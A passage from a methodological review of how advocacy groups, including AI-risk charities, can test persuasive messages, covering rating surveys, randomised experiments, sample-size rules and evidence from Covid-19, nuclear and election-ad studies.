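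### Replies from health researchers

O'Keefe's review provoked several replies in 2018. Joseph Cappella, a communication researcher, defended ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Others pointed to successful health campaigns whose planners had used ratings. Seth Noar and colleagues later reviewed six studies that followed people over time and found that ratings of anti-smoking messages correlated at 0.26 with intentions to quit and 0.20 with quitting behaviour.

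These figures are better evidence than a survey taken at one moment, but they still compare people with one another. Bigsby, Seitz and Cappella had earlier answered part of that objection. They argued that messages can influence smokers' intentions beyond any existing desire to quit, and that ratings are a useful shortcut for finding such messages. But in their own 2013 study, each participant saw four adverts, drawn at random from 100, before reporting their intentions. It was therefore impossible to know which of the four had influenced them, so the study couldn't show that the best-rated adverts worked best.

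*Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 1,514 American adolescents watched either adverts against vaping or unrelated control videos over three weeks. The adverts were rated higher than the control videos at the first session, and the adolescents who saw them were less susceptible to vaping at the end. Viewers' ratings of their own reactions statistically accounted for the whole effect, while their ratings of the message's quality accounted for only a small part. This supports asking "Does this make me worried?" instead of "Is this powerful?"

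But the trial compared adverts from a professional campaign with videos that weren't trying to discourage vaping. Ratings should be able to detect a difference that large. A charity choosing between two competent leaflets has a much harder task because the obviously poor messages are already gone, and political professionals do badly for the same reason. In 2023, *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* described the debate as still open.

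### Testing the best-rated messages on Covid-19

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a team of American researchers used ratings to choose the best of 56 short messages urging people to stay at home, then tested those in experiments, as a careful campaign might (Pink, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2023, *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*). They took 31 of the messages from research on persuasion and picked the other 25 from 600 suggestions by members of the public. In the rating surveys, 1,596 people each scored ten messages on a scale from 1 to 9.

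The comparison was a plain public health message that said how the virus spread and asked people to stay at home. Many of the cleverer messages, including appeals to patriotism and religion and comparisons with war, got lower ratings. Four of the best-rated messages went on to the experiments: those about health workers' sacrifices, overwhelmed hospitals, a sick 26-year-old called Fiona, and protecting vulnerable people.

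The first experiment, in May 2020, compared these four and the plain message with no message at all. The second, about a month later, compared them with the plain message, after the researchers had changed the advice from staying at home to wearing masks, keeping a distance and washing hands. Both measured how much more careful people intended to be than they had been before:

| Message | Rating above the plain message | Experiment 1: effect compared with no message | Experiment 2: effect compared with the plain message |
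|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers' sacrifices | 0.54 | 0.081 | 2.47 |
| Overwhelmed hospitals | 0.46 | 0.159 | 1.76 |
| Fiona's illness | 0.32 | 0.165 | 0.52 |
| Protecting the vulnerable | 0.29 | 0.159 | 1.11 |
| Plain message | 0 | 0.106 | 0 |

The experiments used different scales, so only the order within each column matters. In the first experiment, the best-rated message had the smallest estimated effect, below even the plain message, and was the only one without a statistically significant advantage over no message. In the second, it had the largest estimated effect and did significantly better than the plain message. Pink and colleagues then ran a third experiment with just those two messages and 568 people. The best-rated message did slightly worse than the plain message, by 0.77 points on a 100-point scale, a difference well within the range of chance.

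The favourite may have done well by chance in the second experiment, which on its own would have led researchers to conclude that the ratings worked. Even if none of the four messages was better than the plain one, there was up to an 8% chance that at least one would look as good as the favourite did. The message may also have worked briefly and then stopped working as people made up their minds about the pandemic.

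The study is a good reason not to spend heavily on the winner of a rating survey, but it doesn't show that ratings are uninformative. Pink and colleagues didn't test the messages that people rated badly, so those might have been much worse. The four finalists were all popular, which left little difference for the ratings to predict. The experiments were designed to detect differences of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, so they would often have missed smaller ones.

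In the first experiment, the message about health workers came last of five, but it probably still had a positive effect compared with no message. An organisation that looked only at the ranking might have dropped it for the wrong reason.

### Using ratings without relying on them

Rating and MaxDiff surveys are most useful for shortening a long list of messages. They can identify messages that many people dislike, and lines that perform far worse than others on the same theme, as the AI therapist line did. They can also show that a message appeals to one group and annoys another. These results are good material for follow-up interviews.

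Two inexpensive additions can make the results easier to interpret. Organisers can include a plain factual statement among the messages, as Pink and colleagues did, to see whether the clever versions beat it. They can also follow each MaxDiff question by asking whether any of the messages shown would make the person act. This lets respondents reject all of them, though people who say they would act may not.

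A more direct check is to show each person one message, chosen at random, and then ask for their views on the subject instead of the message. Researchers may not need to wait to see how people act. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a review of 317 studies, found that the differences between messages were very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This finding is about comparisons between messages, so a message that changes attitudes still may not change what people do.

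If an organisation can afford to test four messages this way, it should probably choose three from the top of its ratings and one from near the bottom. If the low-rated message does as well as the others, staff will have reason to trust their next rating survey less.

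## Randomised experiments with a control group

Randomised experiments can measure how much a message changes people's views, which ratings can't. Existential risk organisations have only a handful of such experiments to draw on, and several studies of AI risk messages that look like experiments had no control group.

### Running an experiment

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could persuade British adults to sign real petitions, including the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's "Stop the risk of nuclear war". Their study is a good model to copy, and a charity could test a leaflet or a video in much the same way.

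They preregistered their main analyses, which means they recorded them publicly before collecting any data. Surveys usually contain many questions, and someone who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level should expect about one to look like an effect even if the message does nothing. A charity that names its main outcome in advance can't pick whichever result looks best afterwards.

Participants first said how far they supported the petition. These early answers make the final estimate more precise because the analysis can adjust for differences in initial support. If early and final answers have a correlation of r, this adjustment reduces the number of participants needed by a fraction of r², or about half when r is 0.7. But asking about a subject twice reveals to participants what the researchers are interested in.

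Software then assigned each person to a group at random. About 20% went to the control group and talked to a chatbot about a neutral subject, such as recycling or antibiotics. This placebo takes about as much time and attention as the real message, so the groups should differ only in what they read. A charity testing a leaflet on AI risk could give its control group a leaflet of the same length about gardening. To find out whether a new draft beats the current one, the charity should add a third group that reads the current one.

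Afterwards, everyone answered the same questions and could sign the petition with their real name and email address. In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, with 9,950 participants and different persuasion strategies, the effect was 19.7 points. A leaflet is unlikely to do as well, because Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to spend about seven minutes in a conversation designed to persuade them.

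An effect measured a minute after people read a message may fade within weeks. To check, researchers have to contact both groups again and repeat the questions without showing the message. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, cites earlier research in which about half of the measured effects persisted.

### Dropout and guessing the purpose

Random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start. Suppose 1,000 people watch a frightening video about AI, half of them support regulation, and the video changes nobody's opinion. If it annoys one in ten opponents so much that they close the survey, 500 supporters and 450 opponents remain. Support in that group is now 52.6%, so the video appears to have raised support by 2.6 points, but the increase comes entirely from opponents dropping out.

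Researchers should therefore compare how many people leave each group. Hackenburg and colleagues lost 4.0% of participants after assignment in the first experiment and 2.9% in the second, and found no sign that the losses depended on the chatbot or the persuasion strategy. Even if all 339 people who left the first experiment came from the persuasion groups and none would have signed, their absence could explain only about 5 of the 12.8 points. A charity can also warn everyone about upsetting material before assigning them to groups, so that people who would leave because of it can do so without distorting the comparison.

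Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. A control group doesn't solve this, because people who read about extinction have a reason to exaggerate their fear of AI that people who read about gardening don't. Researchers can measure the problem by varying what they tell participants about the study's purpose. Ji (2026), in *When Reported Intentions Don’t Match Behavior*, did this in an experiment on prediabetes messages with 531 people, telling some the true purpose, some a false one and some nothing.

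Most charities can't afford an extra experiment of that kind, but they can hide the questions about AI among others on crime, schools and health. They can also ask people to do something that takes more commitment than answering a question. People may exaggerate their concern to please a researcher, but fewer will give their email address and agree to receive a campaign's messages, as these petitions required.

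### How many people an experiment needs

If each group has n people and their answers have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ. That 80% is the experiment's power. Statistical significance takes 1.96 standard errors, and clearing that bar four times out of five takes another 0.84, so δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives a rule that is easy to remember:

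n per group ≈ 16σ²/δ²

On a 100-point scale, people's opinions might have a standard deviation of 25. The rule then gives these numbers:

| True difference between two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 |
| 5 points | 400 |
| 2 points | 2,500 |
| 1 point | 10,000 |

Testing whether a message works is therefore much cheaper than choosing between two messages that both work. If one raises support by 3 points and the other by 2, telling them apart takes 10,000 people per message. Whether the larger test is worth the money depends on how much the true effects of messages differ, which researchers have estimated from an archive of campaign advertising experiments.

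Effects are usually small. Climate Advocacy Lab describes a combined analysis of dozens of American climate persuasion experiments, in which the average message changed the mind of about one person in 43, a shift of about 2.3 percentage points. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, the standard deviation is 50 points, so detecting an effect that small takes about 7,400 people per group. Social Change Lab's budget covers about 1,600 participants. If it divided them equally between two countries, with one message group and one control group in each, the smallest shift it could reliably detect would be about 5 points on the 100-point scale.

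An experiment that is too small can mislead even when it finds a statistically significant effect. With 100 people per group, a difference has to reach about 7 points to be significant. If the true effect is 2 points, every significant result in the message's favour will exaggerate it at least threefold.

Comprehension tests can be much smaller. If 60% of readers can correctly say what the old leaflet asks for, and 75% can for the new one, about 160 readers per version are enough to detect the improvement. A small charity could afford that. However, nearly all the experiments on existential risk messages have measured opinions rather than comprehension.

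### Why before-and-after questions mislead

Many researchers skip the control group and ask the same people the same questions before and after they see a message. The Existential Risk Observatory tested ten media items about AI this way, including a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a short explainer from Vox. It ran a separate survey of 50 people from the United States and the Netherlands for each item. Otto reports that respondents' average estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

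The items may well have caused some of that 6.8-point rise. But people who see the same question again right after a video about killer AI can easily tell which way their answer is supposed to move, and some may change it for that reason. Others may change their answer because they had never considered the question before and have now had ten minutes to think. A control group that answered twice, with an unrelated video in between, would have shown how much answers rise without the items.

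The study's other main measure was the share of people who afterwards ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction, or mentioned it for the first time. This averaged 40%. People who ranked AI lower counted as unaffected, so the measure could only show an increase in awareness or no effect. Even if every change were random, with as many people moving down as up, the items would have appeared to raise awareness.

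Results for individual items varied from 26% to 64%, too much to be due to chance alone. Readers of Otto's post wondered whether the CNN report had done well because of Hawking's reputation, until one pointed out that most of it was an interview with a documentary maker, James Barrat. A test of whole media items can't show why one did better than another, because the items differ in speaker, length, format and argument all at once. The same problem affects the finding that videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. All three Dutch-language items were articles, so part of that gap could be due to differences between countries.

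A follow-up study, *AI x-risk in the news*, found raised awareness in 52% of people who saw an item from The Economist and in around 30% of those who saw one from Fox News. It suggested that trusted outlets are more effective. That is plausible, but the items also differed in content. Researchers could test this explanation by showing everyone the same article and varying only the logo at the top.

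Before-and-after surveys are even less reliable for campaigns that last for months, because the news changes people's opinions in the meantime. In the Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans aware of existential risk from AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share had reached 24% by the next survey. A campaign that ran between those last two surveys could have appeared to raise awareness by 9 points even if it had no effect. The figure has since reached 34%, and *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* suggests that faster AI progress and a summer of news about rogue AI may be the cause. The 2023 results are therefore also a poor guide to today's audience, since many more people have now heard the argument.

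### The Harvard audience and Wilson's readers

Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent 13 minutes presenting the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions.

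About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys, estimating the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, but social pressure after an hour with a persuasive speaker could explain it, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge.

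The audience had also chosen to come. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The talk may have affected these people quite differently than it would affect students who chose not to attend.

Newcomers seemed to change their estimates the most. Those who said they had heard "a little" about the subject raised theirs by 12 points on average, while the ten self-described experts lowered theirs by 4. But the first group had only 15 people, and only two of the experts changed their answers. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask about prior knowledge until after the event. People shaken by the talk might have decided they hadn't known much before, which would produce the same pattern.

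Organisers who expect more people than seats could run a randomised experiment by allotting the seats by lottery and surveying the winners and losers a week later. They would need about 240 responses from each group to detect a true effect of 6.4 points if answers had a standard deviation of 25. The losers would have wanted to come as much as the winners, so self-selection couldn't explain a difference between the groups, but the result would apply only to people who want to attend such talks.

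In the pilot study of three-minute texts, Wilson randomly assigned people to read one of four texts, but included no control group that read nothing or something unrelated. The 79% who said their concern had risen therefore can't be compared with a baseline.

Random assignment did make it fair to compare the texts. A story about humans gradually losing control scored highest and an explanation of how AI systems interpret goals literally scored lowest, but the differences were not statistically significant. With 25 readers per text, the study could reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Wilson also reported an effect size of 0.228 and interpreted it as a moderate impact on concern. That statistic, Cohen's f, measures how far apart the four texts' averages were, not how much reading any of them changed readers' concern.

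### An argument about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven arguments, rated it, and gave a second estimate. One argument was a sort of placebo. Like the others, it was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the argument itself was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

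In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. If about 100 of the 500 people moved up and 75 moved down, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in 15. The ten real arguments raised estimates by an average of about 1.3 percentage points. That is much smaller than the rise in the Observatory's study, though that study used videos and articles, which are a different kind of material.

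People rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was the third worst at raising estimates. This suggests that ratings are a poor guide to which arguments raise estimates, but it may also mean that many people responded to the introduction or clicked through without reading. With around 45 people per argument, none of the rankings are reliable, so it would be a mistake to drop the argument from expert opinion because it came last for raising estimates. One reader plausibly suggested that it did poorly because the text gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates, which may have led people with higher estimates to lower them.

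The answer format made a big difference. People chose much lower probabilities when they answered with buttons, perhaps because options such as "less than 1%" made low answers seem normal. With a slider, their answers moved more in both directions, probably because few people could find the same position twice, so some apparent changes of mind were just imprecise slider placement. A charity that switches from a slider to buttons between two surveys could easily mistake the effect of the format for that of its message.

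Counterarguments mattered even more. In the first poll, where each argument came with a list of objections, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the objections in later polls, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. These were separate small polls, so the comparison isn't randomised, but the reversal should worry anyone who has tested a message only on its own, because the public will also hear objections to it.

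### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest controlled experiments on extinction messages about AI. The experiments tested the common complaint that such messages draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Across three preregistered studies in 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain were assigned to read five news headlines with short introductions or to a control group that saw none. The headlines were all about AI's existential risks, all about its immediate harms or all about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten them from real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in quality of writing.

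The extinction headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause such a catastrophe. The effect was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is much better evidence than the Observatory's that a short news item can change beliefs about AI and extinction, because the control group answered the same questions without seeing any headlines. It also suggests that extinction's last place in a ranking doesn't mean the theme is ineffective. But the control group was given no placebo, and the experiments don't show how long the change lasted.

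The experiments found no consistent sign that extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who saw these headlines rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The third experiment was larger, and its estimate was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and not statistically significant. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they saw.

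These experiments also show why preregistration isn't enough. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and three or four would be expected to pass a 5% test even if none of the effects were real, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. On a ten-point version of the question about AI's ability to cause catastrophe, the adjustment raised the p-value from 0.04 to 0.25. They also had to rewrite their questions between experiments because the first version mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, a problem that a few interviews might have revealed sooner.

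### One victim or many

Another experiment tested how to describe a harm, rather than which harm to mention. Researchers wrote pairs of short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. One story in each pair followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Each of the 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, rated their concern before and after reading one story.

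Concern rose after both kinds of story, but without a control group, this finding has the same weaknesses as the Observatory's result. The comparison between the two versions is sounder because both groups read about AI and answered the same questions twice. The stories about one victim raised concern by only 0.06 more on the study's measure, with a standard error of 0.03.

Readers also found the stories about individuals more vivid, and the researchers concluded that this was why the stories worked. That conclusion is less certain, since readers might have called a story vivid because it had already alarmed them.

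The most compelling story, about a person harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one set in an imagined future rather than taken from the news. A charity that warns of extinction can't report on a real victim, but this result suggests that an imagined one may be enough.

### Nuclear winter and retaliation

*Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) tested whether information about a catastrophe could change people's views on policy. Nuclear winter is the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight for years and cause worldwide famine. In January 2023, Ingram surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Half the people in each country answered questions about nuclear winter and then looked at two infographics about it for a minute. Everyone then read fictional news reports in which Russia exploded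 three nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and said how they wanted their government to respond.

| Supported a nuclear strike on Russia | Without infographics | With infographics |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) |
| Democrats | 96 (24.6%) | 66 (15.8%) |
| Other Americans | 62 | 65 |
| All Britons | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) |
| Conservatives | 38 (33.3%) | 27 (22.3%) |

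Ingram reports that the infographics reduced support by 16% in the United States and 13% in Britain. These are relative falls, equivalent to about 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points, which is close to what other research on persuasion would suggest. Ingram describes the results as statistically significant, but in a standard test of these counts, neither country's result is significant at the 5% level. The combined result is, so the information probably had some effect.

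The report emphasises that support fell by a third among people who voted for the parties then in government. In the United States, the fall was larger among Democrats than in the whole sample, which means that support among everyone else did not fall at all. Nuclear winter may matter more to Democrats. But researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find one with a striking result, so somebody should repeat the experiment before designing a campaign around that result.

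Before seeing the infographics, the informed group also estimated how many people would die from blast, radiation and starvation in a major nuclear war. The control group did neither. Making those estimates might reduce people's support for retaliation even without the infographics. Asking both groups for estimates and showing the control group an unrelated infographic would have separated the two effects.

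The War Prevention Initiative summarises two survey experiments in which vivid information about the consequences of a nuclear strike reduced support for such a strike. People were also more willing to support an attack when the president had made the decision than when they had to make it themselves. A small change in the scenario can therefore affect people's answers, even when the message stays the same.

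In a real crisis, people would also hear arguments for retaliation. Sagan and Valentino (2025), in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, propose a way to test messages opposing nuclear use among people who also see conflicting information. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, they found that Americans' attitudes could shift with the arguments they encountered in press reports and with the presentation of conflicting information. A charity can adapt this method by showing half of each group a good opposing argument before asking for their views. That roughly doubles the number of people needed, but it could help the charity avoid choosing a message that stops persuading people once they hear an objection.

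### Whether attitudes can stand in for behaviour

Researchers cannot run an experiment whose outcome is a treaty, and even donations are awkward to measure in a survey, so most ask about attitudes or intentions and hope that behaviour would follow. O'Keefe's review of 317 studies, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, is the best general evidence that this is a reasonable way to choose between messages. Across 22 ways of varying a message, intentions were an especially good guide to which version would have more effect on behaviour.

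If 30% of people shown one message and 25% of those shown another say they would write to a politician, perhaps only 3% and 2.5% will do it, but the survey would still have ranked the messages correctly.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no such agreement between attitudes and behaviour. Across the 15 combinations of chatbot and conversation type in their first experiment, the effect on support for a petition barely correlated with the effect on signing it (0.05). Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, the correlation was 0.18. Giving people facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes and the least effective for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points.

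These correlations are only weak evidence against O'Keefe's conclusion, because they come from just eight strategies. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies' effects on signing were also fairly close together, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, so random error could hide much of any real relationship. Still, measuring attitudes clearly missed some of the strategies' effects, since all eight produced many more signatures but some had no significant effect on attitudes.

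Hackenburg and colleagues have a plausible explanation. In their exploratory analyses, attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition before, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Facts may persuade people who are unconvinced, while existing supporters may need a push to act. O'Keefe's review, by contrast, averaged over many subjects and kinds of message, so its finding could be true on average but not for a particular campaign.

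In climate research too, well-known messages shifted Americans' attitudes but didn't reliably raise donations, and in an experiment in 63 countries the best intervention depended on the outcome measured. An organisation that wants to win over sceptics can reasonably judge its messages by whether they change attitudes. One that wants its sympathisers to contact politicians should test messages on sympathisers, give them a real chance to contact a politician, and count how many do.

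## How much testing gains over choosing without it

The value of testing depends on how much messages differ in their true effects. The best data on these differences come from American election campaigns.

### How much real advertisements differ

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. The experiments covered 617 video advertisements, all for Democrats or against Republicans, and more than 500,000 respondents. Some respondents watched a campaign advertisement and others a public service film on a subject such as smoking or texting while driving. Everyone then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Four of the eight researchers have a financial interest in Swayable, which benefits if campaigns believe testing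 works. But the team analysed every experiment that met its criteria, so no campaign could withhold poor results.

Measured effects would vary even if all the advertisements were equally good, because each one reached a different sample of people. Hewitt and colleagues estimated how much variation this sampling noise would produce and attributed the rest to real differences. That gave them the spread of true effects, τ, which is the standard deviation of the advertisements' real effects:

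| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Spread, τ (points) | 95% confidence interval for τ | τ ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below president | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.90 to 1.99 | 0.63 |
| 2020, below president | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0 to 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 2020, president | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.14 to 0.50 | 0.40 |

The article's text gives the 2018 spread as 1.5 points, but *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects it to 1.4. Hewitt and colleagues put the overall ratio of spread to average at 0.51.

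A spread of a third of a point matters because a campaign pays the same to broadcast a good advertisement as a bad one. In the presidential race, an advertisement one standard deviation above average moved vote choice by 1.19 points, compared with 0.51 points for one equally far below average. The better advertisement therefore persuaded more than twice as many people for each dollar of airtime.

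Hewitt and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much a Senate campaign should spend on testing advertisements. They assumed that an advertisement costs $15,000 to make, each test participant costs $2.50, and a campaign normally wins one vote for every $200 of television advertising. Each simulated campaign made several advertisements, tested them, and spent the rest of its money on showing the one that tested best. The best plan was to spend about 10–13% of the media budget on testing, including the cost of making the extra advertisements, when the ratio was 0.51, and not to test at all when it was 0.01.

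Larger campaigns gained more from testing, even in proportion to their size. Testing added 1,581 votes to the 5,000 that a campaign with $1 million would otherwise have won, and 15,197 to the 25,000 that a campaign with $5 million would otherwise have won. A test costs the same however many people later see the winning message, so a campaign with a wide reach can afford a better test.

An earlier study seems to contradict this, but its experiments were probably too small to detect differences between advertisements. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 points, close to the later figure, but they found no clear evidence that some advertisements worked better than others. Each weekly sample had only 1,000 or 2,000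 people, so a single measured effect could easily be off by several points, which would hide a spread of 0.3 points.

Testing can improve results more in some fields than in elections. Hewitt and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,964 experiments on website design in which the average change made almost no difference, though some changes helped and others hurt. Making such changes without testing them would have gained almost nothing on average.

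### Every method on one scale

Suppose an organisation has k drafts, scores them by some method, and uses the one with the highest score. Compared with picking a draft at random, its expected gain is about

gain = τ × r × E(k)

Here r is the correlation between the method's scores and the messages' true effects. E(k) is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of k random draws from a normal distribution falls on average, which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The method always finds the best draft when r = 1 and does no better than a random pick when r = 0.

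For an experiment, r depends on the number of participants:

r = τ ÷ √(τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of each message's average result. Errors in the control group don't affect the ranking, because they raise or lower every message's measured effect by the same amount.

Studies of forecasts and ratings often report how frequently a method picks the better of two messages. If scores and true effects both follow normal curves, that accuracy also gives r:

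accuracy = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

with the arcsine in radians. The 58% that O'Keefe found for ratings corresponds to an r of about 0.25.

The next table applies these formulas to five messages, using the average of 0.85 and spread of 0.34 from the 2020 presidential race. The sample sizes are based on an assumed standard deviation of 25 in people's answers on a 100-point scale.

| Way of choosing | r | Picks the better of two | Average true effect of the chosen message | Gain over a random pick |
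|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 50% | 0.85 | none |
| Forecaster slightly better than chance | 0.10 | 53% | 0.89 | 5% |
| Ratings, if 58% is right | 0.25 | 58% | 0.95 | 12% |
| Experiment, 625 people per message (s = 1) | 0.32 | 60% | 0.98 | 15% |
| Experiment, 5,400 people per message (s = 0.34) | 0.71 | 75% | 1.13 | 33% |
| Perfect knowledge | 1 | 100% | 1.25 | 47% |

The forecaster's r of 0.1 is only an illustration, but it fits the finding that political practitioners did barely better than chance.

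In this table, an experiment with 3,125 people in total does hardly better than a rating survey. Although it measures the right thing, its results are so noisy that it picks the worse of two messages 40% of the time. An organisation that can afford only a few hundred participants per message shouldn't assume that random assignment makes its choice reliable.

The figure for ratings is much less certain. O'Keefe's result could plausibly lie anywhere from about 50% to 66%, which implies a gain of between zero and 22%. Recruiting more people can make an experiment nearly perfect, but even a very large rating survey measures only what people say they find persuasive.

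When the number of participants is fixed, testing more messages helps only up to a point. An organisation that divides 3,125 people between two messages can expect a gain of 11%. The expected gain is 15% with five messages but 14% with ten, because each message then gets too few participants.

All these figures depend on three assumptions: the messages' true effects follow a normal curve, nobody knows beforehand which drafts are more promising, and the effects of five new drafts would vary as much as those of presidential advertisements did. Five rewordings of one paragraph probably vary less, so testing them would gain less. If one of the drafts is unintelligible, the effects vary more, and even a weak method will gain something by rejecting that draft.

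### Why the winner looks better than it is

The message that scores highest in a test is usually a good one that was also shown, by chance, to more receptive people. With five messages and 625 people for each, the winner would appear to move opinion by about 2.1 points on average, but its true effect would average only 0.98. The exaggeration grows with the number of messages, because testing more of them makes it more likely that one will get a very high score by chance.

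A simple correction pulls the winner's result back towards the average:

best estimate = average of all messages + r² × (winner's measured effect − average of all messages)

In the smaller experiment r² is about 0.10, so only a tenth of the winner's apparent lead is likely to be real. In the larger experiment r² is 0.5. The correction requires a value for τ, which an organisation that has tested only five messages can't estimate well from its own data. It can use a figure from similar research, or test the winner again on new participants. The retest result isn't biased by selection, because nobody used it to choose the message. The Covid-19 message about health workers, which won one experiment but not the next, was probably a lucky winner.

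If all the drafts were tested on equally large samples, it still makes sense to use the message with the highest score, because no other draft is more likely to be the best. The exaggeration in its measured effect matters when an organisation uses that figure to tell donors how many people it will persuade, or to decide whether a campaign is worth running.

### Whether general rules could replace testing

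If some kinds of message reliably worked better than others, organisations could choose those kinds without testing. Hewitt and colleagues looked for such patterns in their archive. Research assistants recorded each advertisement's features, including tone, the speaker, the emotions it appealed to, whether it cited facts, and how professional it looked. The team then checked whether features that went with larger effects in one set of elections also did so in the others.

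Only one of 39 comparisons across elections gave a consistent and statistically significant result. "Pushier" advertisements did more to improve people's opinion of a candidate in both sets of 2020 elections, but they had no such consistent effect on vote choice. Even this rule would be hard to apply, because the assistants barely agreed on which advertisements were pushy. The reliability of a single person's rating was 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement.

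Within one set of elections, the main features together accounted for up to 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, according to the errata. A formula that accurate would beat the smaller experiment if it also worked for the next election, but features that predicted success in 2018 did not do so in 2020. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a message's effect depends on what voters have recently heard from the other side and in the news. News about AI also changes quickly, so rules from an earlier year may not hold for messages about AI either.

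Researchers can easily find false rules in noisy results. Coppock and colleagues point out that their 59 experiments produced a few large, statistically significant effects on opinions of the candidates, including a negative one in May and a positive one in October. If journals had published only those, theorists could have explained them by the advertisements' timing or content, even though the differences were probably due to chance.

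Evidence from outside elections supports general rules somewhat more. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, a 2021 review by Daniel O'Keefe and Hans Hoeken, combines 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story or how frightening to be. The two options typically differed in persuasiveness by about 0.2 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10. For 28 of the 30 choices, the range of effects expected in a new case included zero, so the option that usually persuades more could persuade less. Accounting for the audience or the subject made little difference to this.

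One of the two exceptions was giving more evidence instead of less. The other was a sales technique called "disrupt-then-reframe", in which the persuader confuses people with an odd phrase and then quickly offers a reason to agree. An organisation that wants people to understand a risk has good reason not to use this technique.

O'Keefe and Hoeken advise writers to "play the odds", and for some choices the odds are fairly good. Stories were more persuasive than other formats by an average correlation of 0.067, with an expected range of −0.107 to 0.237 in a new case. If effects follow a normal curve, the story should be more persuasive nearly four times out of five. A strong fear appeal should beat a weak one about two times out of three. These figures may be too favourable, because journals are more likely to publish studies that found a difference. They also apply to messages that differ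 in only one respect, whereas real drafts usually differ in many, and a rule about stories doesn't help a writer judge whether a particular story is any good.

Writers who have no money for a test can therefore reasonably use rules to decide what to write. Rules are also a useful source of ideas for drafts to test.

### Whether the gains survive outside the survey

Survey participants watch an advertisement to the end and give an opinion a minute later, while people at home may be cooking as it plays and may not vote for another month. The errata include an estimate that the effect measured in a survey is about 100 times the effect of an advertisement in the field (1.51 points against 0.015).

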